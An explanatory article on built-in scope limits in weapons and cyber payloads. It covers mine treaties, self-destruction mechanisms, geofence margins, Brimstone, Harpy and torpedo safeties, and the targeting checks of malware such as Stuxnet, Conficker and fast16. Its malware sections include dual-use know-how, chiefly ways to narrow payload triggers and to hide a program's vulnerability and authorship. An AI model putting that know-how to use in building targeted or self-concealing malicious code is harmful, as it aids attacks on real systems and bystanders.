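# Built-in scope limits in autonomous weapons and cyber payloads

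## What is a built-in scope limit, and what kinds are there?

A built-in scope limit is a mechanism inside a weapon or malicious program that restricts where, when, against what or how often it acts after people release it and stop steering it. Examples include a timer that destroys a landmine some weeks after soldiers lay it and a line of code that makes a computer worm exit after a set date. Treaties have required such limits since at least 1907, when states agreed to them for naval mines.

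Those mines are still a problem. In July 2026 Ukraine's navy found an anti-landing mine adrift in the Black Sea near Odesa, moved it to a safe area and blew it up, according to a short Ukrainian-language report, BlackSeaNews' *У Чорному морі біля Одеси виявили дрейфуючу корабельну міну*. Romania, Bulgaria and Turkey have neutralised more than 150 drifting mines in the same sea, according to MarineLink's *Romania Destroys Drones Drifting Near Offshore Gas Project* (2026). A simple contact mine that has come adrift has no crew or link to whoever laid it, and it cannot tell a landing craft from a ferry.

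The 1907 rule is Article 1 of Hague Convention VIII, which governments adopted after the Russo-Japanese War to reduce the danger from unattended and drifting mines, according to *Evolving Legalities of Post-Conflict Mine Clearance*. In the text that the U.S. State Department publishes, unanchored contact mines must be built to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored contact mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes must become harmless when they miss. Just Security, a law and policy site, invoked the one-hour rule in 2026 against Iran's mining of the Strait of Hormuz, where the International Maritime Organization estimated that there were about 80 mines in the shipping lanes, according to gCaptain's *IMO Estimates There Are 80 Mines in Hormuz’s Shipping Lanes* (2026). The one-hour limit applies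 there only to any unanchored contact mines Iran laid.

The rule has limited legal force. Article 6 allowed powers that did not yet own such mines to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no deadline, and Article 7 confines the convention to wars in which every belligerent is a party to it. Plotnikov (2025), in *International Law on Naval Mines*, notes that Russia never joined and finds it impossible to establish with certainty whether Ukraine accepted the obligations. Plotnikov nonetheless argues that the rules spell out duties of distinction and precaution that bind every belligerent, whether or not it joined the convention. On this view, the rules also cover influence mines, which go off when they sense a ship nearby and which the 1907 text does not mention. In engineering terms, the rule requires the mine itself to contain a mechanism that makes it harmless with nobody present.

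### Limits, supervision and orders to stop

A fielded agent is a weapon or program that someone has released and that acts without step-by-step human direction. Examples include the mine off Odesa, a missile that homes in on a radar, and a worm that copies itself from one computer to the next. A fielded agent need not be intelligent.

An operator can restrain a fielded agent from outside by watching it and stepping in, or by sending it an order to stop. Both methods need a working link and a person who notices the error in time. A scope limit needs neither, because the check runs inside the agent. For example, a torpedo designed to deactivate after a miss will do so even if the submarine that fired it has sunk. However, designers and operators have to set the limit before release, based on what they know then, and can't revise it afterwards.

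After surveying malware from 1982 onward, Raymond, Conti and colleagues (2013) drew much the same line for software in *A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage*. They call a control passive when the program acts on its own observations and code, and active when an outside decision-maker sends commands or new code. A hybrid control combines the two, as when a program checks a machine's configuration before deciding whether to contact its server. Scope limits are the passive controls, plus the built-in half of the hybrid ones. The match is imperfect because they list a counter that caps a program's copies as an active control. The counter is certainly a scope limit, and it looks passive by their own definition, since it runs on the program's own code and no outsider decides anything.

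People use the phrase "kill switch" for any signal or condition that stops a system already released, so it can refer to either a remote order or a scope limit. The switch is a remote order if a person sends the signal, and a scope limit if the agent tests for the condition itself.

### Five kinds of limit

Scope limits differ in what they restrict, and the table gives a weapon and a program for each kind. Two of the weapons, the American HARM missile and the Israeli Harpy, attack radars. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) compares them at length. The programs all come from the survey by Raymond and colleagues.

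| What the limit restricts | Weapon | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Place | An anchored mine that becomes harmless when it breaks its mooring | Conficker A, a 2008 worm that did not infect machines with a Ukrainian keyboard layout or network address |
| Time | A landmine with a self-destruction timer | Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, which exited if the date was later than 24 June 2012 |
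| Target | HARM, which homes on radars | Stuxnet again, which tampered only with certain Siemens controllers attached to certain motor drives |
| Number of actions | Harpy, which can hit one radar and cannot return | Melissa, a 1999 email virus that mailed itself to only 50 address-book entries |
| Contact with the operator | An unanchored mine that becomes harmless within an hour of the layer losing control | Flame, a 2012 program whose servers could send it a module that wiped it from the machine |

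Some of these limits are physical and others are instructions in code. Harpy carries one warhead and destroys itself in using it, so no software fault can give it a second attack. Melissa's limit of 50 recipients was a number in its code, and it applied to each copy rather than to the virus as a whole. A per-copy limit does little to restrict the total spread of anything that copies itself. If every recipient had opened the message and had 50 new contacts, one infected computer would have led to 50 more, then 2,500, then 125,000, without any copy exceeding its limit.

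Limiting a program to a particular place is harder than limiting a mine, which a cable can hold in position. Conficker checked the keyboard layout as a proxy for location, so it would have spared a Ukrainian speaker's laptop in Toronto.

Flame fits its row least well. Flame wiped itself only when an order arrived, so the wiping counts as a remote order to stop in the sense above. Only the ability to receive that order was built in. The unanchored mine, by contrast, must become harmless because control has ended.

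Stuxnet appears twice because real agents usually combine limits. Its date check ran before installation and restricted where the worm could install itself, while its hardware check restricted the payload. The payload is the part of a cyber weapon that produces the intended effect, as distinct from the part that gains access. Stuxnet spread to machines outside the Iranian plant, but Raymond and colleagues report that it was inert on those without the right equipment.

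### How a munition ends

A munition can end in more than one way when its limit runs out. Diplomats defined the terms for these outcomes in 1996, in Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which sets rules on landmines and booby-traps. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published the text in *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005).

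- A **self-destruction mechanism** works automatically, sits inside the munition or attaches to its outside, and secures the munition's destruction.
- A **self-neutralization mechanism** works automatically, sits inside the munition, and makes it inoperable.
- A **self-deactivating** munition becomes inoperable automatically because a component it cannot work without, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted.

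Self-destruction removes a mine's main charge. A mine that has neutralised or deactivated itself still lies in the field with its explosive inside, and looks like a live one to a farmer who later walks there.

Self-destruction and self-neutralization both require a timer to run and then a detonator to fire or a switch to move. Self-deactivation only requires a component, such as a battery, to run out. Because mechanisms sometimes fail, the drafters paired them with self-deactivation as a back-up. Article 6 requires forces that scatter anti-vehicle mines by aircraft or artillery to use, to the extent feasible, mines with an effective self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism and a back-up self-deactivation feature. Scattered anti-personnel mines must comply with the protocol's technical standards on self-destruction and self-deactivation.

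Article 3 prohibits states from using a self-deactivating mine if its anti-handling device can still function after the mine no longer can. An anti-handling device activates when someone tampers with the mine. If a limit shuts off a weapon's main function but not a secondary one like this, the weapon seems inactive but is still dangerous.

None of this applies to anti-ship mines at sea, which Article 1 excludes. The article does cover mines laid to interdict beaches, so an anti-landing mine like the one off Odesa is a borderline case.

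### Dead-man switches

A dead-man switch acts when an expected signal stops arriving. For example, a train driver must keep holding a handle, and the brakes go on if the driver collapses and lets go. The 1907 rule for unanchored mines similarly requires them to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them.

The switch detects only a loss of contact. Designers decide separately whether that loss restrains the weapon or triggers it to act. They will want to restrain it if they most fear a weapon operating without its owner's control. They may want it to act if they most fear an enemy who cuts the link to win. Scharre describes a motive of this kind, in which a military might give a drone authority to select and attack targets so that it could still defend itself when an enemy jams its communications. If engineers tied that authority to the loss of the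 link, losing contact would widen what the drone may do.

A dead-man switch can make a weapon either stop or strike when it loses contact. Ordinary lost-link procedures fall between the two, with an uncrewed vehicle flying home or circling, for example. Having a dead-man switch therefore doesn't by itself make a weapon safe. Its safety also depends on what the switch does and who can cut off contact, because an enemy with a jammer can disarm a weapon that is built to stop or trigger one that is built to strike.

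### Why limits matter more as supervision falls

Amended Protocol II generally requires anti-personnel mines either to disable themselves or to be guarded. Under Article 5, soldiers may place mines that lack the required self-destruction and self-deactivation only inside a marked area, with fencing or another barrier to keep civilians out and military personnel to monitor it. They must clear the mines before abandoning the area, unless they hand it to another state's forces that take on the same duties. Outside such areas, mines must have both mechanisms, except that certain directional mines may be used without them for up to 72 hours beside the unit that placed them. Article 5 also releases a force from its duties when enemy action drives it out and makes compliance impossible, which leaves the mines in place with neither guards nor a timer to disable them.

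Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the general reason for such a trade. Any autonomous system will sometimes do what its operator did not intend, so its damage potential matters, meaning the harm it could do before a person can correct it. That depends on how dangerous the task is, how long correction takes, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.

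The anti-radar weapons show how this works. Suppose several of them share a seeker and a targeting program, and a fault in the program makes them all mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. HARM flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely target, so it would hit a wrong object only if one lay in its narrow field of view during that time. Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. It is more likely to find a wrong target, and its operators may be unable to recall it, but it can still hit only one. Scharre then imagines a reusable drone that hunts radars with several missiles and stays up for 8 to 24 hours. If a person must approve each strike, that person can halt the attacks once the fault becomes apparent. Otherwise, the drone can keep attacking until it runs out of ammunition.

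Suppose, using invented figures, that the drone carries eight missiles and makes one wrong attack every ten minutes from launch. An operator who stops it after half an hour limits the damage to about three attacks. With no operator and no link, only the drone's missile supply and any limits built into it can cap the damage. The missile supply alone would allow eight wrong attacks. An expiry one hour after launch would reduce that to about six, and a geofence, a stored boundary outside which the drone must not attack, could reduce it to none if nothing inside the boundary resembles a radar.

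Scharre uses the argument mainly to defend keeping a person in the loop, and does not offer built-in limits as a replacement. But Scharre also assumes that autonomous weapons could be lawful in some settings only if their operation is sufficiently restricted in time and space, which requires scope limits or something equivalent. Nominal supervision does not remove that need. Scharre says that a steering wheel in a self-driving car at highway speed gives an inattentive driver only the illusion of control, and an operator watching a weapon that attacks faster than people can react is in the same position.

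One argument against built-in limits is that identical systems share their flaws. A thousand munitions with the same faulty timer may all fail to expire, whereas a thousand soldiers will not all make the same mistake at the same moment.

### Three tests

A limit can fail by letting an illegitimate action through (a missed stop) or by halting a legitimate one (a false stop). A limit that makes neither error on the proving ground must also work in real use, where three conditions are hard enough to serve as tests.

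An adversary may interfere with a limit to make it fail or to make it stop the weapon at the wrong time. They may jam a signal (drown it out), spoof it (replace it with a false one), hack the system, or exploit behaviour that has become predictable. The question is whether the limit still works despite this interference.

Another is reuse. Plotnikov cites a statement by Ukraine's foreign ministry that Russia seized Ukrainian naval mines after occupying Crimea in 2014. A captured mine would still have any device that disarms it when its cable breaks, but the first owner's care about where to lay it would not carry over to the new owner. If the weapon is software, its new owner can also copy it and remove the limit.

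The last is the operator's own wish for effect. The Morris worm of 1988 checked whether a computer already had a copy, to avoid accumulating copies on one machine. Its author, Robert Tappan Morris, made it skip the check one time in seven so that it would be harder to eradicate. The worm spread much faster than he expected and degraded much of the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. Raymond and colleagues attribute the speed to incomplete testing and a poor grasp of how fast the worm could spread, but Morris, not an enemy, had deliberately weakened the limit.

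## How does a weapon tell where it is, how long it has run and what it is aimed at?

Every scope limit depends on a measurement. A geofence needs a position, an expiry date needs a clock, and a target check needs a sensor that responds to the target and to as little else as possible. The sensor usually measures only a stand-in for what the designer cares about. A radar receiver, for example, can detect a transmission but can't identify who owns the transmitter.

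### How a geofence works

Throughout a flight, geofencing software repeatedly estimates the aircraft's position, compares it with a stored boundary, and predicts whether the aircraft is about to cross that boundary. If so, the software makes the aircraft turn back or land or, if it is a weapon, disarms it.

A weapon usually gets its position from satellite navigation, such as GPS. Commercial drones rely heavily on it, according to *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021), and either the drone or a ground station can compare the position with the boundary. Only the onboard check still works once contact is lost. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026) still describes onboard GPS alone as the typical arrangement and a single point of failure.

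The software treats the boundary as a polygon and checks whether the aircraft is inside it. One method, ray casting, draws a straight line outward from the aircraft and counts the edges it crosses. An odd number means the aircraft is inside. Another method follows the boundary and counts how many times it circles the aircraft, with zero meaning the aircraft is outside. Some cases are harder to decide, such as when a line passes exactly through a corner.

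The prediction matters because an aircraft can't stop instantly. If the software reacts only at the boundary, the aircraft will cross it. Designers therefore add an inner boundary, far enough back that the aircraft can still respond in time.

### Safeguard, a geofence separate from the autopilot

Most drones run their geofence on the autopilot's own hardware and software (Stevens and Atkins, 2016, *Multi-Mode Guidance for an Independent Multicopter Geofencing System*), so a fault that sends the drone off course can also disable the fence. *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, by Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues, illustrates the danger with an MQ-8 Fire Scout, a helicopter drone that stopped responding to commands in 2010 and entered protected airspace around Washington.

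A team at NASA's Langley Research Center built Safeguard, a separate unit for small and midsize drones. It has its own GPS receiver, inertial sensors and altimeter. The idea is that engineers can thoroughly check a very simple system, then use it to constrain a complicated autopilot that would cost far more to certify.

*SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes three boundaries. Before take-off, the operator loads a hard boundary that the drone must never cross. Safeguard then calculates how far the drone could still travel after a shutdown, and places a terminate boundary that distance inside the hard one. A warning boundary lies further in, at a multiple of the same distance, and the operator can adjust the multiple.

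Both inner boundaries move as the drone's speed changes. Ignoring air resistance, a drone falling from 30 m takes about 2.5 seconds to reach the ground. It would travel about 5 m forward at 2 m/s and about 15 m at 6 m/s, so the faster drone needs three times the buffer.

When the aircraft crosses the warning boundary, Safeguard signals the autopilot, which can try to steer away. If the aircraft also crosses the terminate boundary, Safeguard signals a separate mechanism that can cut the motors or open a parachute without relying on the autopilot.

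In one series of flights, the team flew a drone back and forth across a boundary without connecting Safeguard to its controls. Safeguard gave no false alarms and missed no crossings. In another test, a drone flew at 8 m/s towards a forbidden zone above a road junction and backed away after the warning. Two more approaches at lower speeds had the same result. The team then simulated an autopilot failure in which the drone did not respond to the warning. Safeguard triggered a landing at the terminate boundary, and the drone stayed out of the zone.

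These tests support the case for separation, but conditions were mild. Many of the flights, including the simulated failure, used a landing instead of a power cut to spare the aircraft. Young and colleagues had not yet properly accounted for wind or made the hardware more rugged. Their backup for GPS was a network of small ground transmitters, which an attacker is unlikely to have in enemy territory.

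### The safety margin in numbers

Civil regulators list the main factors that determine how large a drone's margin should be. Traficom's *SORA risk assessment*, guidance from the Finnish transport agency, tells drone operators to count navigation error, flight error, map error and delays. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Operational volume, ground risk buffer and adjacent area* adds the turn radius of a fixed-wing aircraft. A weapon needs a much larger margin because it flies faster than these drones and may lose satellite signals for longer.

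Take a fixed-wing weapon flying at 50 m/s straight towards its boundary. If the system needs one second to detect the problem and begin to respond, the weapon covers 50 m in that time. It then turns. The radius of a level turn is

r = v² / (g × tan φ)

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and φ is the bank angle. At 45 degrees the tangent is 1, so the radius is 2,500 / 9.81, or about 255 m. A weapon that meets the boundary head-on moves forward by one full radius before it is flying parallel to the boundary.

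Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, which follows a method from the German aviation authority, uses half this radius for the manoeuvre. A drone that can hover would stop in that distance by tilting backwards at the same angle. A fixed-wing weapon can't hover, so it needs the full radius.

Navigation is the largest source of error. An inertial system starts from a known position and adds up the accelerations and rotations it measures. It needs no outside signal, but its errors accumulate. Satellite fixes correct them, and without those fixes the error grows without limit, according to VectorNav, which makes such systems. If the drift is one nautical mile (1,852 m) per hour, the weapon could be 926 m from its calculated position after 30 minutes without satellite signals. The software cannot determine the direction of the error, so the designer has to assume the worst one.

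| Part of the margin | At 50 m/s | At 100 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| One-second delay | 50 m | 100 m |
| Turn at 45 degrees | 255 m | 1,019 m |
| Drift after 30 minutes | 926 m | 926 m |
| Total | 1,231 m | 2,045 m |

At 50 m/s, drift makes up three-quarters of the margin. At 100 m/s, the turn becomes the largest part because its radius grows with the square of the speed. Wind adds to both margins, and a 10 m/s tailwind would carry the slower weapon about 90 m further during the delay and the turn.

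The margin also takes up space the operator may want to use. Inside a square zone 3 km on each side, a margin of 1,231 m leaves a square about 540 m on each side, or roughly 3% of the area. With the same margin, a 10 km square keeps about 57% of its area. Letting the margin grow during the flight, much as Safeguard's buffers grow with speed, would recover some of this space. The weapon would start with 305 m for delay and turning and add about 31 m for each minute since its last satellite fix.

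A drift of one nautical mile an hour is also optimistic for a cheap weapon. An accelerometer that misreads by a constant amount b produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. VectorNav's *What is an Inertial Navigation System?* gives typical errors of 10 thousandths of g for consumer sensors and 0.1 thousandths for tactical ones. After one minute, that error alone produces a position error of about 177 m for the consumer sensor and less than 2 m for the tactical one. Woodman (2007), in *An introduction to inertial navigation*, found an average error of over 150 m after 60 seconds in a system built on small chips. Adding magnetometers, which sense the Earth's magnetic field, cut this to about 5 m.

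A weapon with cheap sensors and no satellite signal may be unable to enforce a useful geographic boundary after a few minutes, because the error in its estimated position grows. Its designer can make it stop once the possible error is too large, which will end some legitimate missions, or let it continue and risk that it fails to stop at the boundary. A margin for this error doesn't protect against a false satellite signal, which can make the estimated position wrong by any amount.

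### Timers, batteries and fuel

Time is much easier to measure than position, because a clock needs no outside signal. A quartz oscillator that runs 20 parts per million fast or slow will be off by less than a minute after 30 days. A time limit also caps distance. In still air, a weapon that flies at 50 m/s for 30 minutes can't get more than 90 km from its launch point.

The difficulty with a self-destruction timer is that five steps must all work. The battery must still hold enough charge, the clock must have kept counting, a switch must close, a detonator must fire and the main charge must explode. If each step works 99 times in 100, independently of the others, the whole chain works about 95 times in 100, and about 49 mines in a field of 1,000 would fail to destroy themselves.

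A dying battery disables a mine without any such chain, provided that the mine's fuze (the device that sets off the explosive) can fire only with electrical power. Faults also tend to have opposite effects in the two mechanisms. A broken connection in a self-destruction circuit can leave a mine active indefinitely, whereas one between the battery and the fuze disables the mine early.

The same figures show why Amended Protocol II pairs the two mechanisms. If the battery in the example runs down as intended in 99% of the mines that failed to explode, the expected number still active falls from 49 to about 0.5. The true number could be lower, because a flat battery that stops the timer from firing also stops the fuze.

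Battery exhaustion leaves the explosive in the ground, and its timing is imprecise because temperature and use affect how long a battery lasts. The method also fails if a part that does not need the battery, such as a spring-driven striker, can still set off the charge.

A missile's battery life and fuel limit how long it can operate and how far it can fly, so an upgrade loosens those limits. A better battery gave a newer version of the British Brimstone missile 30% more engagement time and helped extend its maximum range by more than 20%, according to Janes' *UK MOD awards MBDA contract for Brimstone 3B advanced software upgrade*. Reported flight times also vary for Harpy, the radar-hunting weapon from the previous section. Scharre gave a figure of more than two and a half hours, while *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* reports that its maker now advertises nine.

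When a weapon runs out of fuel, its flight ends, but its warhead may still be dangerous. A designer who wants the wreck to be harmless has to add a separate mechanism. The U.S. Navy says a circuit in its Mk 48 torpedo erases the software at the end of the run. This keeps the software from whoever finds the torpedo, but does not remove the explosive.

### Brimstone: a search area and a radar image

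Brimstone, an air-launched missile that the Royal Air Force bought to destroy armoured vehicles, combines a geographic limit with a target fingerprint and self-destruction. Mulholland (2006), in *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*, lists its settings: the target's position, the distances at which the missile starts and stops searching, and the distance at which it destroys itself.

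The missile flies out without searching until it reaches the first of these distances. Its radar then sweeps the ground ahead in strips, and software classifies what the radar detects. If something matches, the missile tracks and attacks it. If nothing matches before the search ends, the missile flies on to the self-destruct point. Provided its estimate of its own position is right, the missile does not attack vehicles outside the search area, even if they look exactly like targets.

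The radar works at 94 GHz, a frequency high enough to produce detailed images for the recognition software, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. These images can help distinguish a tank from a car, but they can't show which army owns the tank or whether its crew has abandoned it or is trying to surrender. The missile's maker, MBDA (2025), offers laser guidance for static targets that reflect too little radar to register well.

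Mulholland reports 21 hits from 22 missiles in trials. This is good evidence that the seeker finds its intended armoured targets, but much weaker evidence of how well the missile rejects everything else. Testing that would require trials with buses, tractors and empty search areas.

Brimstone's radar fingerprint check suited the war its designers had in mind, in which large formations of enemy armour would fill the search area. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the check was as accurate as before, but there were more objects it might confuse with a target, and a mistake would do more harm. FlightGlobal (2008) reported that the missile's radar and its fire-and-forget use, in which nobody guides it after launch, had troubled military planners since it entered service. The RAF paid for a new seeker that would let a person guide the missile, to reduce the risk of hitting the wrong thing.

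### Harpy: a radio signal

Harpy recognises a target by its radar transmissions. According to *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, the operator chooses the area it circles and the radar frequencies it searches for. Harpy flies there by a programmed route or GPS and dives on a matching transmitter when it detects one. Its maker, IAI, advertises that operators can launch it without knowing where the target is.

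Harpy's receiver measures features of a radio signal, such as its frequency and direction. A school or a parked lorry gives off no radar signal, so it will not attract the weapon. But Harpy can't detect what is around a radar, so a military radar on a hospital roof will match just as well as one anywhere else. A matching signal also doesn't show whether the radar belongs to the enemy, a neutral state or the operator's own side.

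If the radar switches off, Harpy can break off its attack and go back to circling in search of a target. If the radar was a legitimate target, this is a false stop from the operator's point of view. Harpy may still attack another matching transmitter later, and its search ends only when it runs out of fuel or reaches another limit.

IAI's later Harop carries a camera and a two-way data link, so an operator can look at the target, approve the attack and call it off if the situation changes. Like Brimstone's new seeker, this lets a person judge what the original sensor could not measure, but the Harop's operator can do so only while the link works.

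### Torpedoes: a change of heading

A torpedo that circles back can sink the submarine that fired it. The American Mark 37 carried an anti-circular-run switch to prevent this. The switch used the torpedo's gyroscope, which tracks heading, and tripped when the torpedo had turned too far. It did not measure the submarine's position, so a large turn served as a proxy for heading back toward the submarine.

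Accounts differ on what the switch shut down. Carlson, writing for Warfare History Network, describes a device that disables the warhead after a 180-degree turn. In an account published by the Naval Submarine League, a former weapons officer of the submarine USS Abraham Lincoln says it stopped the motor. The officer's version deserves more weight because he had to use the switch in an emergency.

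In early 1961 a submarine crew was testing a Mark 37 torpedo in its storage rack when someone plugged in the test cable upside down. This activated the torpedo's battery and started its motor. The battery was heating up inches from the warhead, and the motor was running faster and faster. The crew turned the submarine to trip the switch that would stop the motor, but the gyroscope was still caged (locked in place, as it is before launch) and did not register the turn. They finally moved the gyroscope with a hand crank on the test equipment, which tripped the switch and stopped the motor.

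The switch worked, but the sensor feeding it was not active when the crew needed it. The torpedo was running in a rack, and the designers had built the check for a torpedo in the water.

Other torpedo limits use simpler measurements. According to NavWeaps, an American homing torpedo built between 1949 and 1952 had settings for how far it ran before searching and for the minimum and maximum depth of its search. The first setting keeps the search away from the submarine that fired the torpedo. The minimum depth can keep a torpedo meant for submarines below the hulls of surface ships. A torpedo can measure its depth from water pressure without any outside signal, but depth does not distinguish an enemy submarine from a friendly one.

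This torpedo also searched in circles, so a heading check couldn't treat every turn through 180 degrees as a fault.

### What to do when the link is lost

A lost-link procedure relies on a timer that resets with each message from the operator. The vehicle starts the procedure when the timer reaches a set value. Hills, weather and distance often interrupt radio links, so a short wait causes false stops, but a longer wait lets the vehicle travel further without supervision. At 50 m/s, it covers 500 m in ten seconds and 3 km in a minute. If only the operator's orders keep the weapon inside its area, the safety margin has to include that distance.

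The designer must then choose what happens next:

- **Return.** The vehicle flies back towards its operator, where contact may resume. It needs a reliable position and a safe route, and an armed weapon flying home is a danger to its own side.
- **Land.** This ends the flight quickly, but the vehicle needs suitable ground, and whoever finds it may keep it. Some loitering munitions can be recovered, while a missile has no way to land.
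- **Circle.** Waiting in one place gives the link time to recover. It also uses fuel, so the procedure needs a second time limit and a final action.
- **Continue.** The vehicle carries on with its task, and only its other built-in limits still restrain it.

Operators can steer the Mk 48 torpedo through a wire that trails back to the submarine, and if the wire breaks, the torpedo switches to homing on its own, according to Lockheed Martin's *5 Fast Facts About the MK 48 Heavyweight Torpedo* (2025). This makes military sense, since a torpedo that became useless whenever its wire broke would be a poor weapon. But any restriction on where it searches has to be in place before the wire breaks.

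Designers can combine these responses. A drone might circle for two minutes, disarm its warhead before leaving the target area, and then fly home. But these steps can conflict with other limits. The direct route home may cross a forbidden zone, so the designer has to decide in advance which rule takes priority. In Safeguard, the fence takes priority because the terminate signal goes to a separate mechanism that the autopilot does not control.

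A drone can also lose its link and satellite navigation at the same time, for example when an enemy jams both. If it then tries to return, it relies on the same drifting position estimate as its geofence. After half an hour at the drift rate assumed above, it could miss its landing site by more than 900 m.

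## How does a cyber payload recognise its target and know when to stop?

A malicious program identifies its target from information on the infected computer, such as the date, the language setting, the names of installed programs and the hardware attached. These readings are often exact. A serial number, for example, either matches or doesn't. But most of them are only indirect evidence of what the attacker wants to know, as a radio signal is for Harpy.

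### Limiting the payload does not limit access

Designers can restrict either the payload or the part of a cyber weapon that gains access, and leave the other unrestricted.

In March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP hid credential-stealing code in official releases of Trivy, a security scanner, and then used the same infrastructure to release a program that wipes computers with Iranian settings, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported. The security firm Aikido found that the program checks a computer's time zone and language and targets the machine if either is Iranian. If the targeted machine is part of a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers that run applications together, the program wipes every machine in the cluster. On clusters outside Iran, it instead installs a backdoor on every machine, which gives TeamPCP access without wiping anything.

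The sabotage program fast16 dates from 2005, according to SentinelOne research reported by The Hacker News (2026). It altered the results of high-precision calculations, and it was designed to copy itself across a whole facility so that all the infected computers would produce the same wrong answers. An engineer who repeated a calculation on a second infected machine would have seen no discrepancy.

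Limiting which systems malware can reach doesn't limit what its payload does to them. Malware confined to one company's network can still destroy the company's safety systems along with the intended target if it carries an unrestricted wiper. Malware can also do harm just by spreading, as the Morris worm did without a destructive payload.

### What malware checked for between 1982 and 2012

Raymond and colleagues compared 18 programs, from Elk Cloner, a 1982 Apple II virus, to Flame in 2012. Nearly all contained some control, though their programmers often had reasons other than restraint for including it.

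The most basic control is a check for earlier infection. The Stoned virus of 1987 moved a floppy disk's original boot record to another part of the disk. A second infection would have overwritten that saved record, so the virus skipped disks it had already infected. Later programs left a marker in memory or in the Windows registry for the same purpose. This check limits how many copies run on one machine, but not how many machines the program reaches.

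Checking the system version can even extend a program's reach. Conficker read the version of Windows to choose an attack method that would work on it.

Date checks can start an action or end one. The Jerusalem virus delivered its payload on any Friday the 13th, and Michelangelo deleted data on 6 March. Both viruses stayed on the machine and could act again when the date came round, so neither date was an expiry date. Welchia, a worm from 2003, did expire, on 1 January 2004. It tried to remove another worm, Blaster, from the computers it infected and to install the missing security patch, so an end date made some sense as a way to clear up after the repair. However, each copy relied on its own computer's clock, so Welchia would have run for an extra year on a machine whose clock was a year slow.

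MyDoom stopped spreading on 12 February 2004, eleven days after it began flooding its target with traffic. Stopping the spread does not remove existing copies from infected computers.

Melissa's cap of 50 recipients did little to restrict its total spread. Raymond and colleagues suggest that a program could instead mail itself only to entries in the victim's address book with certain email domains, telephone prefixes or surnames. Such a rule could limit the whole outbreak, because every copy would follow it. MyDoom had a weaker restriction: it avoided certain domains, including .gov and .mil.

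The first version of Conficker looked for a Ukrainian keyboard layout and a Ukrainian network address. The address indicates location more directly than the keyboard layout, but it is less reliable because many networks hide their computers behind a shared address. A program can determine its location more accurately by also examining nearby routers.

The narrowest checks looked for specific attached hardware. One version of Stuxnet's check required at least 33 motor drives from particular makers. At the other extreme, Flame's operators decided when to remove it. Their removal module could reach only copies that were still contacting a server, so a copy on a disconnected laptop would have remained.

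Some programs also stop when they detect a debugger or a virtual machine (a simulated computer that analysts use to study malware safely). Conficker, for example, deleted itself if it detected such analysis. This restricts where the program acts, but it protects the author's secrets rather than ordinary victims.

### The framework

Raymond and colleagues sorted these controls by the part of cyberspace they concern. They built on *A methodology for cyber operations targeting and control of collateral damage* (Fanelli and Conti, 2012), which argued, against the conventional view, that attackers can confine cyber effects to legitimate targets. The framework has five "planes". It divides the logical plane using the OSI model, a standard seven-layer description of computer networking, and assigns the lowest layer to the physical plane.

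The table marks each control as passive (the program decides), active (a person decides) or hybrid.

| Plane | Controls |
|---|---|
| Geographic | Someone near the target plugs in a device or leaves an infected USB stick for an employee to find (active) |
| Physical (layer 1) | Check attached devices, serial numbers or the type of electrical connection (passive); spread only through particular removable media (active) |
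| Logical: data link (2) | Check the local network protocol, or the hardware address, which identifies the adapter's maker (passive) |
| Logical: network (3) | Check whether the network address belongs to the target organisation or area (passive) |
| Logical: transport (4) | Check for transport protocols typical of industrial control systems (passive) |
| Logical: session (5) | Check for message fields that utility control centres use (passive) |
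| Logical: presentation (6) | Check the encryption, encoding or character set (passive) |
| Logical: application (7) | Check software, versions, computer and domain names, date, and signs of a virtual machine or debugger (passive); cap the number of copies (active) |
| Cyber persona | Check for a particular user, email address or online identity (passive); report identities to a controller (active) |
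| Supervisory | A person gives orders through a command server (active); operators send new targeting code (hybrid) |

The geographic plane covers attacks in which a person has to be near the target, so it is not a geofence. A check of the computer's location, such as Conficker's, belongs mostly to the network layer.

The framework also lists four effects that an attacker would want to avoid, with ways to prevent each:

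- **Infecting the wrong machines.** Designers can stop the program from copying itself and deliver it by targeted email instead. This is more precise but less reliable, because the email may arouse suspicion and usually needs the recipient to open something.
- **Running the payload on the wrong machines.** Designers can reserve the decision for a person, or use detailed reconnaissance to write a narrow trigger.
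- **Revealing the vulnerability that gave access.** Encryption, protection against tampering and payloads that erase themselves from memory make the program harder to study.
- **Revealing who wrote it.** The same methods help, as does the use of common programming languages and code libraries.

The first two precautions directly benefit bystanders, while the last two mainly protect the attacker. The last two can conflict with the first two, because a detailed target check can reveal the intended target and something about the attacker.

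The framework lists what a designer could check but doesn't include failure rates, so a designer can't use it to judge whether, for example, a domain name is a safer basis for a limit than a network address.

### Anyone with the code can read a plain check

A plain check compares a reading with a value in the code and continues or stops depending on the result. Analysts who have the code can read even a very narrow check. *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that analysts at Symantec and Carbon Black described the one in fast16 in May 2026. Fast16 interferes with high-explosive simulations in two engineering packages, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, and only when the density of the simulated material passes 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium has a density of about 19 under ordinary conditions and passes 30 only under the kind of shock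 compression that an implosion bomb produces, so a car-crash simulation in the same software would run normally.

This fingerprint identifies an activity but not who is carrying it out, so if the program reached a weapons laboratory in the attacker's own country, the fingerprint would match that laboratory as well as it would match one in Iran.

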